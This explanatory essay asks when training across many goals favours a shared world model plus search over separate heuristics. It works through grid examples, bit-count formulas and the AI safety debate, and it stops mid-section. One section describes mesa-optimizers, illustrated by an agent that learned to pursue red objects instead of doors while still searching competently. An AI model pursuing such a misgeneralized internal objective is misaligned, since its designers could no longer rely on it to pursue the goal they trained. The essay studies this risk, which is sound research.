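# Sharing one world model across many goals, and when this favours search over separate heuristics

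## World models, goals and search

A world model predicts the state that will follow when an agent takes a given action in a given state of its environment. An agent with a world model can work out how to reach a goal by comparing the predicted results of different actions, while an agent without one needs a rule of behaviour that already suits the goal. Both approaches work, and which is more efficient depends largely on how many goals the agent has to reach in the same environment.

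A robot that delivers parcels in one office building could store a separate set of directions for each room, with an instruction for every corridor it might be in. Or it could store one floor plan and a method for finding routes on it. If the robot only ever serves room 214, the directions are probably the better choice, because most of the floor plan is irrelevant to reaching that room. If it serves four hundred rooms, the directions take up four hundred times as much space, while the floor plan stays the same size.

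The choice between search and separate heuristics also arises when nobody designs the agent by hand, and training instead adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the network behaves well. One argument in AI safety is that training on diverse tasks favours combining a world model with search, because the network can then handle many tasks with one model.

### States, actions and goals

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. A *state* is a description of the situation with enough detail to predict what happens next. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The *transition function*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state,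 and the *value function* of a policy gives the expected total future reward from each state under that policy.

Researchers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with a factor of 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore favours reaching the goal sooner.

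The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, includes the reward along with the states, actions and transition function, which is awkward for an agent with many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) leave out the reward and use a *controlled Markov process*, which has only the other three parts. They specify goals separately. The simplest kind of goal is a set of states to reach, with a time condition such as "at the next step" or "eventually". Simple goals can be combined into sequences and alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. A plain goal state is easy to convert back into a reward, which is 1 in that state and 0 in every other.

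In this section, a world model is an approximation of the transition function in which every probability is within some fixed error of the true one, as Richens and colleagues define it. They distinguish this from a looser usage, in which a network "has a world model" if its internal activations represent the current state of the environment. The difference matters for planning, because a robot that knows where it is also needs to predict what each move would change before it can plan a route. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things now called world models, and adopts a broad definition that includes structure and state as well as dynamics.

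### What stays fixed when the goal changes

One world model can be shared across many goals because the goal does not appear in $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Pressing the lift button has the same effect whether the parcel is for room 214 or room 310, so a record of one errand helps predict the effects of actions on every other. In Zhu's definitions, a training example for a policy contains the history so far, the task and the action taken, while one for a predictive model contains the history, the action and the next observation, but not the task. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, also build a learning system for humanoid robots on the premise that physical laws do not vary with the task, whereas two tasks can require conflicting actions in nearly the same state.

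Some collections of tasks don't share the dynamics that a single world model relies on. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) counts a change in any part of the decision process as a new task, and gives locomotion as a case where only the reward differs, which favours sharing a model. *Reinforcement Learning* calls this case multi-goal learning and reserves "multi-task" for problems whose dynamics differ too. Different games are an example, since knowing the rules of chess doesn't help predict what happens in a racing game. A single video game can present the same problem if it generates a new layout for each level.

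Sharing one world model also fails when the robots differ, because the same command moves an arm and a drone in different ways. Zhu allows for this by making the dynamics depend on an extra variable for the agent's body. Zhu's remarks on control imply a subtler case. Many robots issue high-level commands, such as a target position for a gripper, which a lower-level controller converts into motor signals. The world model then predicts the behaviour of the robot and controller together, so a new controller can change the transition function even if the hardware and the room stay the same.

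Tasks can share a world model only in part. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) assigns each task its own transition dynamics and combines several world models to cover them. The benefit of sharing depends on how much of the dynamics the tasks have in common, which can't be judged from their names alone.

The true transition function does not change with the goal, but a learned one can be inaccurate for a new goal, because that goal can send the agent into situations that the training data hardly covered. *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark that changes the goals in widely used test environments, found consistent failures of this kind across several families of world model. One model trained on Push-T, a task about pushing a T-shaped block, did badly on a variant called Avoid-T, which required only ordinary movement in two dimensions. The variant's states and actions were each familiar from training,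 but their combinations were not. A learned model is therefore reusable across goals only to the extent that its training data covered what those goals require.

### A grid with 1,024 possible goals

A small environment lets us count the resources each approach needs. Our example is a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 cells. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the agent can try to move up, down, left or right. Walls stand between some neighbouring cells, and a move into a wall or over the outer edge leaves the agent where it is. The walls are fixed and the moves are deterministic. Every cell can be reached from every other, a condition that Richens and colleagues also impose on their environments and call *communicating*.

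Any cell can be the goal. The agent receives its own cell and the goal cell as input, but not the walls, so anything it needs to know about the walls must be in its memory. All 1,024 goals share one transition function, which makes the grid close to the best case for sharing a world model.

### Three designs

*Separate heuristics* are policies, one per goal, that share nothing. In the grid, each is a table with a move for every cell. At run time the agent picks the table for the current goal and looks up the move for the cell it is in, which takes almost no computation. If a goal has no table, the agent has no behaviour for it, even if it has a good table for reaching the neighbouring cell.

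In writing about search, "heuristic" can also mean a rule of thumb that speeds up the search, such as first trying the directions that shorten the straight-line distance to the goal. In the LessWrong essay *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) observes that such rules tend to depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. They therefore belong with the shared model, and "separate heuristics" does not refer to them.

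A *goal-conditioned policy* is a single policy that takes both the state and the goal as input. It stores one function, usually as the weights of a neural network, and choosing an action takes one pass through that network. At worst, such a policy is as large as the 1,024 tables combined. It can be far smaller because good behaviour for different goals overlaps. For example, from inside a walled-off corner with one exit, the first moves are the same for every goal outside. A network can exploit this overlap without containing a map, which makes this design the serious alternative to a world model.

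The remaining design is *model plus search plus goal*. It stores the transition function and a search procedure, and the goal arrives at run time. In the grid a very simple search is enough:

1. Mark the goal cell 0.
2. Mark 1 on every cell from which a single move reaches the goal.
3. Mark 2 on every unmarked cell from which a single move reaches a 1, and carry on in this way until the agent's own cell has a number.
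4. Move to a neighbouring cell, not behind a wall, whose number is one lower, and repeat until the agent stands on 0.

The numbers are distances to the goal, so the procedure in effect computes a value function on demand. For a new goal, the agent stores nothing new and starts marking from a different cell. johnswentworth calls this kind of search *retargetable*, meaning that it works for a wide class of goals and only the goal input changes.

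Real environments have too many states to mark one by one. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) follows the same pattern with camera images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a model learns from recordings without rewards to predict how actions change that list. The planner takes candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores each prediction by its distance from the encoded goal image. Changing the goal means supplying a different image. Such planners commonly carry out only the first action and then plan again from the new observation, which Zhu recommends as a check on prediction errors.

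*Model-based* agents predict outcomes and use the predictions, while *model-free* agents learn a policy or a value function without doing so. However, a model-based agent need not search when it acts. Its designers can use the model as a simulator to train a policy, which then acts without the model. Zhu describes the optimization in this case as amortized into the policy's parameters, so the agent has in effect planned in advance.

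The other complication is that a trained network could have learned a model and a search procedure internally, even if its designers think of it as a plain policy. A goal-conditioned policy and a planner both take in a state and a goal and output an action, so an observer who sees only the network's behaviour on familiar goals might never find out that it is searching.

### Bits, training data and run-time computation

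The designs incur three kinds of cost, and no fixed exchange rate converts one into another.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write down a program or policy in a fixed language. One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options, and two bits specify a choice among four, such as the four moves in the grid. The count depends on the language, but between general-purpose programming languages it differs by at most the length of a program that translates between them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a long maze, where listing every turn of the path takes many bits but a general maze-solving procedure is fairly short. The procedure in that example receives the maze as input, so its description length doesn't include the maze. An agent in the grid isn't given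 the walls, so it has to store them as well as the procedure.

Whether training favours short descriptions is disputed. In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov objected that the usual training methods favour networks with small weights, which he distinguishes from networks that a short program could describe.

*Training data* is the experience an agent needs before it performs well, usually counted in steps taken in the environment. For a physical robot, this can be the hardest of the three to get, because every step takes time and some steps break things. A design with a short description can still need a lot of training data.

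*Run-time computation* is the work done each time the agent acts. Separate heuristics are hard to beat on this measure, because search uses little memory but has to recompute what a table would store. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect pressure towards short descriptions to favour learned search and pressure towards fast execution to work against it.

### Why it matters whether training produces search

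Hubinger and colleagues supplied the terms AI safety researchers use to discuss this. The *base optimizer* is the training process that selects a learned system. It is usually gradient descent, which improves a network by making many small changes to its weights. A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned system that itself searches for actions, plans or other outputs that score well on some objective represented inside it. A system does not qualify just by producing good results. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but its designer did all the searching.

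Hubinger and colleagues worry that training might produce a system that optimizes powerfully when nobody intended it to, and that the system's objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the objectives can differ because they only have to agree on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects instead of the doors. The wrong objective is dangerous because the agent's search still works in the new maze, whereas an agent following a stored table of moves would more likely blunder about outside the setting the table was made for.

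If a network keeps its goal separate from its search procedure, engineers who can locate the goal might be able to replace it, and johnswentworth lists this as one possible alignment strategy.

There is at least one small case of learned search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network trained by a model-free method to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a walled grid. They found parts of a transition model in the network, along with mechanisms that extend candidate paths and prune those that hit obstacles. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, but leave open whether modern AI agents optimize a goal internally.

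## Why diverse tasks are said to favour learned search

Training can improve an agent's behaviour either by adjusting the network's stored rules until they suit every task, or by building a network that works out what to do once it knows its task. Hubinger and colleagues compared the two with a simple formula, in which the second becomes more attractive as the number of tasks grows.

### Dividing a training budget

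The formula measures effort in bits of optimization power, which count how many times a selection process halves the set of candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, or ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that reliably reaching a given level of performance always takes a minimum number of bits. Either the base optimizer or the learned system can supply these bits.

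Suppose there are $N$ tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a system that can do $x$ bits of optimization whenever it runs, and the rest on tuning the system's stored policy. The tuning has to cover all $N$ tasks, so each task receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

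The $x$ is not divided by $N$ because at run time the system can spend all its effort on its current task. The model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that maximizes this total, subject to $f(x) \le P$.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify $f$. For example, let $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. At any $x$, one more bit of run-time optimization uses about $2x$ bits of training, which could instead have given each task $2x/N$ bits of tuning. More search therefore helps until $2x = N$, so the best $x$ is $N/2$. At about 63 tasks, the best $x$ reaches $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6, and search uses all 1000 bits.

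| Tasks | Best $x$ | Tuning per task | Total per task | Total per task without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1000.25 | 1000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

Search makes little difference with ten tasks, but triples what each task receives with a hundred. Beyond a hundred tasks, the total with search stays at 31.6, while the total without search keeps falling.

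The best $x$ doesn't depend on $P$ until the budget runs out. If we raise $P$ to 100,000 and keep 40 tasks, the best $x$ is still 20, but tuning now gives each task 2,490 bits, and search supplies less than 1% of the total. Long training on a fixed set of tasks should therefore produce a system that relies mostly on tuned rules, even if it searches a little. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that this was true of many networks, because developers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. They named Go, chess and shogi as exceptions, where the best programs used a hand-written tree search. They attributed its success to the number of different positions that can arise.

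### Adding the cost of a world model

In the table, a little search is worthwhile even for a single task, because $x^2$ has no constant term and is close to zero for the first fraction of a bit. But an agent that isn't told how its environment works has to learn a world model before it can search at all.

We can extend the formula by adding a one-off cost $W$ for learning that model. Hubinger and colleagues' version has no such term. An agent that searches now gives each task $(P - f(x) - W)/N + x$ bits, while an agent that doesn't still gives each task $P/N$. Search is better when

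$$N > \frac{f(x) + W}{x}.$$

With $x = 10$ and $W = 500$, the right-hand side is $(100 + 500)/10 = 60$. At 60 tasks, both agents provide 16.7 bits per task. Above 60, the agent that searches provides more.

That threshold is for $x$ fixed at 10. If $x$ can be adjusted in training, the lowest threshold is about 45 tasks, at $x = \sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$. This agent uses half its bit budget for the world model and half for search, leaving none for tuning. If the world model takes 900 bits, only 100 remain for search, so $x$ can't exceed 10 and the threshold rises to 100 tasks. If the world model takes more than 1,000 bits, the agent can't search, however many tasks it has.

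These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $f$ or $W$ for a real network. $W$ measures the training required, which may not match the number of bits needed to store the finished model.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that each task needs a completely different policy matters most. If a tenth of the benefit of tuning instead carries over to every task, and only the other nine-tenths has to be divided among them, a bit of tuning is worth $0.1 + 0.9/N$ bits to each task. This never falls below 0.1, so the effective number of tasks never exceeds ten. The best $x$ in the original formula then can't exceed 5, and the 45-task threshold can't be reached. The same is true of the threshold for any overlap above about 2.2%.

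Real tasks often overlap by more than that, as routes out of the grid's walled-off corner do. Tasks need common dynamics to share a world model, but common dynamics tend to make their policies overlap. For example, two errands in the same building use many of the same corridors. Search has the greatest advantage when tasks share their dynamics but call for different actions in the same states.

It can also be hard to say what $N$ is. Hubinger and colleagues compare an environment that has fixed large-scale features and random details with one that has two distinct families of similar instances. It isn't clear which is more diverse, so they suggest varying the diversity at one level and holding the others constant. The relevant number for the formula is how many different policies the tasks require, which may be much smaller than the number of tasks.

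The formula also assumes that the cost of learning to search doesn't depend on $N$. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same in every environment, though they accept that the cost won't be completely independent of $N$. If the cost were $Nx^2$, the two $N$s would cancel and the best $x$ would stay at half a bit for any number of tasks. If it were $\sqrt{N}x^2$, the best $x$ for 100 tasks would be 5 instead of 50. So the argument for search is much weaker if each new task needs its own tricks for searching efficiently.

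The extended formula counts the world model only once, so it applies only when the tasks have the same dynamics. If every task had its own dynamics, the agent would need a separate model for each, and a budget of 1,000 would cover two models that take 500 each. An agent that receives a complete map as input doesn't have to learn one, so $W$ drops out and the original formula applies.

### Search as a way to compress a policy

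Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument based on compression, which concerns the length of the learned program instead of how training effort is divided. Base optimizers tend to favour simpler programs. If good performance requires a complicated policy, a procedure that computes the policy may be much shorter than the policy itself. This advantage should be greatest when situations differ in detail but share a high-level structure, as chess positions do. There is no such advantage in tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules produce perfect play, or in classifying random noise, which has no structure to exploit.

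The compression argument doesn't need many tasks. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which the training environment contains only one maze, and they suggest that strong pressure for short programs could still produce a system that solves every maze.

That changes if the agent also has to store the walls. A single path passes only a small fraction of them, so for one destination the list of turns will often be shorter than the map. If the agent has to learn its environment, the compression argument therefore also depends on the number of goals.

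The two arguments have different implications for avoiding learned search. Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion to train many narrow systems instead of one general system follows from the budget formula. The compression argument gives less reason to expect this to work, because even a narrow task can have a long solution that a short solver can find.

### Why search methods might carry over between goals

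johnswentworth observes that rules of thumb for searching efficiently depend on the environment rather than the goal. This suggests that adding goals mostly doesn't increase the effort search requires, as it would if each goal needed its own rules. The essay explains why the rules might carry over from one goal to another.

One general way to produce such rules is *problem relaxation*. The agent ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer to guide its search on the full problem. In the grid, it could ignore the walls, so that the distance between two cells is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, can use this estimate to explore the most promising cells first, and the same formula works for all 1,024 goals.

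johnswentworth gives an everyday example. Someone with a full calendar who needs to go shopping should find a free hour before choosing a shop. The same rule helps with planning meetings, workouts and holidays, but is much less useful to someone with plenty of free time. johnswentworth's explanation is that physical laws, human laws, money and time constrain nearly everything we do, and the same few constraints tend to be the tightest for many different goals.

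Subgoals are another reason to expect reusable search. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a pathfinding program works out routes to places along the way, such as Sacramento. Each of these is a pathfinding problem with a different destination. An agent with one final goal may therefore have many intermediate goals, all of which one retargetable search procedure can serve. These subgoals can count towards $N$ in the budget formula.

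How much subgoals strengthen the case for learned search depends on whether they keep changing. An agent that always makes the same drive could memorise each leg of it. johnswentworth treats stored solutions as a way to speed up search, but this agent would no longer need to search. Different starting points or unexpected road closures would give it subgoals that it could not have memorised.

Thane Ruthenis argued in a comment on the essay that agents in the real world often face new situations, for which they can't have memorised a response, and that if failure is fatal, this selects directly for general problem-solving. This argument does not depend on any preference for compact programs. johnswentworth agreed that the essay had missed this point.

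Ruthenis also describes how a collection of heuristics might develop into a shared world model. At first, each heuristic contains only the knowledge it needs, so one part of the network learns what cats look like and another learns what mice look like. But a cat nearby changes the chance that a mouse is nearby, so combining the two kinds of knowledge improves predictions. Ruthenis expects this merging to continue until the network has a single world model. The heuristics might then share a planning procedure too, since keeping a separate copy for each would waste memory.

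If this is right, a network could acquire its world model in stages, with each stage improving its behaviour, so it wouldn't need all of $W$ before seeing any benefit. The argument is weakest at the step from shared knowledge to a model that a planner can use. A few connections between the "cat" and "mouse" parts of the network could improve both predictions without creating anything the agent could search. Ruthenis also points out that an early heuristic aimed at a good proxy for the real goal might already earn most of the reward, which would leave little pressure to replace it.

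### Whether gradient descent prefers short programs

Ivan Vendrov disputed the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), mainly because a short program can be very slow. Bogosort sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. Its code is extremely short, but it is too slow to be useful for all but very short lists. Human programmers like short programs because they are easier to write and understand, while gradient descent adjusts a network that can do only a fixed amount of computation. Any computation the network uses for search can't be used to run a better set of heuristics.

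Vendrov made an exception for environments with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. Heuristics don't help much there, so there are few alternatives to search. This case is close to the budget formula's assumption that each task needs a completely different policy.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as search. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best one. People don't search much by that standard, since they may consider only a few dozen possibilities when solving a hard problem. johnswentworth meant any process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns plans that achieve them. A goal-conditioned policy that handled enough goals could arguably meet this looser definition without predicting any consequences. Arguments for general-purpose search in johnswentworth's sense therefore don't show that a network will compare predicted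 outcomes.

Vendrov commented that johnswentworth's essay had made him substantially more inclined to expect learned algorithms like A*. He thought general methods for generating heuristics were a strong reason to expect them, but that the argument from subgoals applied only to recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly.

Recurrence matters in the grid example because the marking procedure described earlier repeats one step until the numbers reach the agent's cell. A program can include that step once and loop over it, but a network without a loop needs separate layers for each repetition, which removes much of the saving. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, have no loop within a single pass. However, a language model that writes out its reasoning uses the same weights for every word and takes its earlier output as input, so it can repeat a step.

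Vendrov still rejected the claim that gradient descent favours short programs. johnswentworth had based that claim on how much of the space of possible networks each solution occupies. If a solution fixes only 100 of a network's 1,000 parameters, the other 900 can take many different values. That solution therefore has far more versions than one that fixes 900 parameters, so training should be more likely to find it.

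Vendrov replied that if so few parameters mattered, it should be possible to shrink a model such as GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. He said that in practice *distillation*, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, could roughly halve the size before performance dropped sharply. He gave no source for this 2022 estimate. His alternative explanation was the preference for small weights, which he attributed to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

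In the same discussion, Lucius Bushnaq questioned both parts of this reply. If half the directions in which the parameters could move made no difference to performance, the set of equivalent networks would already be very large. Those directions also need not correspond to parameters that can be deleted. For example, if only the product of two weights matters, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, but setting either to zero breaks the network.

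Bushnaq also thought that small weights and low complexity might be related. He had mathematical results suggesting that networks with fewer and smaller independent features occupy broader regions of good performance, which makes them easier for training to find. He called this something like a complexity measure, but wasn't sure it was equivalent to description length. Vendrov said it would be a crux for him if a preference for small weights were shown to be roughly equivalent to a preference for low complexity. Even then, having few features is different from being a short program with a loop, so the result would support a preference for simplicity more directly than a preference for search.

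Gradient descent also has to be able to reach a good design. It makes small changes that improve performance, but Hubinger and colleagues note that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. They expect learned search to be more likely in larger networks and in networks that can save intermediate results.

### Evolution experiments with changing goals

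Biologists have studied the related question of whether selection under changing goals produces parts that several goals can share. They usually look for *modularity*, meaning that a network divides into groups with many connections inside each group and few between them.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in 2005 by evolving logic circuits on a computer. *Evolution of Modularity*, an online essay about the experiments, explains that selection for one fixed function produced a tangle of connections. Modular circuits appeared when Kashtan and Alon switched every 20 generations between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways, which they called *modularly varying goals*.

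They also evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". One goal was to detect a pattern on the left and a pattern on the right, and the other was to detect a pattern on either side. When the goals alternated, the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the results. Only this final part had to change when the goal changed.

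In 2022, a group including Bushnaq tried to reproduce the neural-network experiment. They got tangled networks with both fixed and alternating goals, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method did not help. The replication wasn't exact, since they used a simpler way of choosing which networks reproduced, and they had not yet tried the logic circuits. They suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals could favour networks specialised for that switch. They proposed using many goals with common subproblems and never repeating one, which would be a better test of whether diversity produces shared parts.

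Other results suggest that changing goals alone are not enough to produce modularity. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), the effect appears only when goals change at certain frequencies, and it may not appear in other types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated gene networks with alternating targets and found no increase in modularity for any combination of parameters. The result was the same when only half of the target was involved.

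Selection can destroy modules as well as create them. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) explains that non-modular designs are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even when a simulation starts with a modular design, there are so many ways to add connections between modules that one of them almost always improves performance. This is a reason to doubt that selection will find a clean division between model, search and goal just because one exists.

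*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) compared selection for performance alone with selection that also penalised connections. The penalty produced networks that were significantly more modular and better able to evolve further. Bushnaq guessed that weight decay might have a similar effect in machine learning, although he hadn't seen anyone test it as a connection penalty.

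*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) describes a situation closer to multi-task training, where a network has to handle many tasks with one set of weights. In the paper, one set of genes had to produce different activity patterns under different conditions, keeping the old patterns while acquiring new ones. Modularity arose without goals that changed over time.

None of these experiments required a network to plan or to predict the results of its actions. They are evidence that selection finds reusable parts only under some conditions.

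### A slot for goals

If training produces a reusable world model and search procedure, the network also needs some way to set what the search looks for. johnswentworth expects something like a search module that takes an explicit objective as input. We can call that input a goal slot.

Different goals could fill the goal slot, and the argument for having the slot does not show that any particular goal would occupy it permanently. A parcel robot gets its goal from the delivery request, while an agent planning a long journey sets its own subgoals one after another. In Ruthenis's account, several heuristics might use the same planner at different times, so the agent's behaviour would reflect a mixture of goals that need not be consistent.

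Learned search alone would not produce the agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagine, which learns to seek red objects instead of doors. Training also has to store a lasting, wrong objective in the network. This seems most likely when the reward stays the same throughout training and the agent isn't told its goal, because the network then has to represent the goal itself. But that kind of training provides only one final goal, so a world model is worth learning only if it helps across changing situations and subgoals. Training with many explicit goals makes reusable search more useful to the network and a stored final goal less useful.

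## Counting bits to find how many goals repay the model

A planner with a goal slot needs only a few extra bits for each new goal, while a collection of separate heuristics needs another whole policy. But the planner must also store a world model and a search program, which the heuristics don't need. Comparing the total bits in each gives the number of goals at which the planner becomes the shorter program.

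### The break-even formula

Let $H$ be the number of bits in one heuristic. Separate heuristics for $n$ goals then take $nH$ bits. The planner takes $M$ bits for the world model, $C$ bits for the search program and $G$ bits to name each goal, or $M + C + nG$ in total. The two totals are equal when

$$n^* = \frac{M + C}{H - G}.$$

The numerator is the number of bits the planner needs only once, and the denominator is the number it saves on each goal. If $n^*$ is not a whole number, we round it up. If a heuristic is no longer than the name of its goal, the planner saves nothing per goal, so no number of goals makes up for the bits in the model.

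$M$ appears only once because all the goals share the same dynamics. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes the same assumption about reusing a model. $M$ measures storage, while $W$ in the training-budget formula measures training effort. The count excludes run-time computation.

### Four descriptions of one grid

In the 32-by-32 grid, a heuristic is a table with one of four moves for each of 1,024 cells. Each move takes two bits, so $H = 2{,}048$. Naming a goal cell takes 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so the planner saves 2,038 bits per goal. We assume $C = 1{,}000$, or about 125 characters of program text, which would be a very terse version of the marking procedure.

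The most compact model is a map of the walls. It needs two bits per cell, one for a wall on the right and one for a wall above, so $M = 2{,}048$. The break-even number is $3{,}048 / 2{,}038$, or about 1.5, so searching with the map takes fewer bits in total than separate heuristics once there are at least two goals.

A larger model lists where the agent ends up after each move from each cell. There are 4,096 combinations of cell and move, and each result takes 10 bits, for a total of 40,960. This table takes fewer bits than separate heuristics once there are 21 goals. It is 20 times the size of the wall map because its format can describe any deterministic world with 1,024 states and four actions, including one where a step to the left sends the agent to the opposite corner. The wall map only works for worlds where each move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell or leaves it in place.

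The most general model stores a probability for every possible result of every move. With 8 bits per probability, this takes $4{,}096 \times 1{,}024 \times 8$ bits, or about 33.6 million. The model breaks even at 16,465 goals, but the grid has only 1,024 single-cell goals, so separate heuristics for all of them would take fewer bits.

Most of those probabilities are zero, even on a slippery floor where a move might take the agent to any neighbouring cell or leave it where it was. Each move has at most five possible results. Four probabilities are enough to describe them, since all five sum to one, and the whole table takes 131,072 bits.

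| Model of the grid | Bits | Goals needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall map | 2,048 | 2 |
| Table of deterministic moves | 40,960 | 21 |
| Table of probabilities for nearby cells | 131,072 | 65 |
| Table of probabilities for all cells | 33,554,432 | 16,465 |

If the chance of slipping is the same everywhere, a wall map and one 8-bit number hold the same information as the third table in fewer bits. This brings the break-even number back to two goals, although a search program that handles chance would probably be somewhat longer.

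These differences persist in larger grids. In a grid of $S$ cells, a heuristic takes $2S$ bits. A wall map also takes about $2S$ bits, so it still takes fewer bits than separate heuristics once there are two goals. The table of deterministic moves takes $4S \log_2 S$ bits, so its break-even number is roughly $2\log_2 S$ goals, or about 40 for a million cells. The full probability table takes $32S^2$ bits, so its break-even number is about 16 goals per cell.

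Compound goals don't solve this problem. There are more than a million goals of the form "visit this cell, then that one", but an agent with tables for both cells can follow one table and then the other, so such a goal doesn't require another 2,048 bits.

The assumed value of $C$ matters much less than the choice of model. A search program ten times as long would raise the first break-even number from 2 to 6 and the second from 21 to 26.

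The case for the planner therefore depends mainly on how compressible the world is and whether the agent's model uses that compressibility. All four formats can describe the original grid correctly. A network that has learned where the walls are and how moves work in general is like the wall map, while one that has memorised individual transitions is closer to the tables.

### Compressing the heuristics too

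The comparison has favoured the planner so far because only the wall map exploits the grid's regularity. A heuristic shorter than a table of moves would be "move towards the goal", with a list of exceptions for cells where a wall makes that the wrong move. If 5% of cells, or 51, are exceptions, and each takes 10 bits to name and two bits for the correct move, the list takes 612 bits.

The planner now saves only 602 bits per goal. It takes six goals for these savings to offset the size of the wall map, and 70 to offset the size of the table of deterministic moves.

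The 612 bits exclude the general rule and the name of the goal, which this heuristic also needs. Adding 10 bits for the name changes the results to 5 and 69. But a better code for the set of exceptional cells could reduce the list to about 390 bits, which would raise the results to about 8 and 110.

The 5% is an assumption too. In a winding maze, the agent often has to move away from the goal to reach it. With more than 170 exceptions, or about 17% of cells, the list is longer than the original table, and the heuristic might as well use the table.

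In a nearly open grid, there might be only ten exceptions per goal. A heuristic then takes 120 bits, and the wall map saves bits only if there are at least 28 goals. But a grid with so few exceptions probably has few walls, so we should compress the map as well. There are 1,984 places where a wall could stand, and naming one takes 11 bits. If the grid has 20 walls, a list of them takes 220 bits, and the break-even number falls to 12 goals.

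Some environments have simple dynamics but require complicated calculations to act well. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Hanlin Zhu, Baihe Huang and Stuart Russell about *action values*, the expected total rewards after each action if the agent then behaves optimally. In some families of environments, a circuit that computes the transition function can be exponentially smaller than one that computes these values. This is a reason to expect a shared model to save bits after only a few goals, but it doesn't settle the comparison, because a heuristic only has to pick the best action, which may be much simpler than calculating how good each one is.

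### Whether the model's cost is fixed

The formula treats $M$ as the cost of a complete model. An agent with only a few goals might manage with less.

Suppose every cell in the grid has a light that follows its own repeating schedule, and each schedule takes 16 bits to write down. A complete model now takes 18,432 bits instead of 2,048, so sharing it saves bits over separate heuristics only when there are at least ten goals. If none of the goals involves the lights, the agent can leave them out of the model, as the heuristics already do, and the threshold returns to two goals.

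Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what a model can leave out. They consider planners that work by repeated updates. The planner starts with a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, and updates it for a policy $\pi$ as follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

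The new number for state $s$ is the expected immediate reward plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the expected value of $v$ at the next state $s'$. The action $a$ comes from the policy, and $s'$ comes from the model. Repeating this *Bellman update* produces the policy's value function.

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get the same results from either model, even if the models predict different next states.

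For example, suppose an action always leads to a room worth 5. A faulty model predicts an equal chance of a room worth 0 and a room worth 10. The expected value is 5 in both cases, so the update can't reveal the error. A second function that assigns 1 to the first room and 0 to the other two reveals it, because the correct expected value is 1 and the faulty model gives 0.

### How many demands the goals make

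Grimm and colleagues also calculated how quickly additional policies and functions narrow the choice of models. They assumed that the rewards are known and that there are $S$ states and $A$ actions. Each of the $SA$ state-action pairs has $S$ transition probabilities, of which $S - 1$ are free because they must add up to one. Specifying a model therefore takes $S(S-1)A$ numbers, which is the dimension of the set of all possible models.

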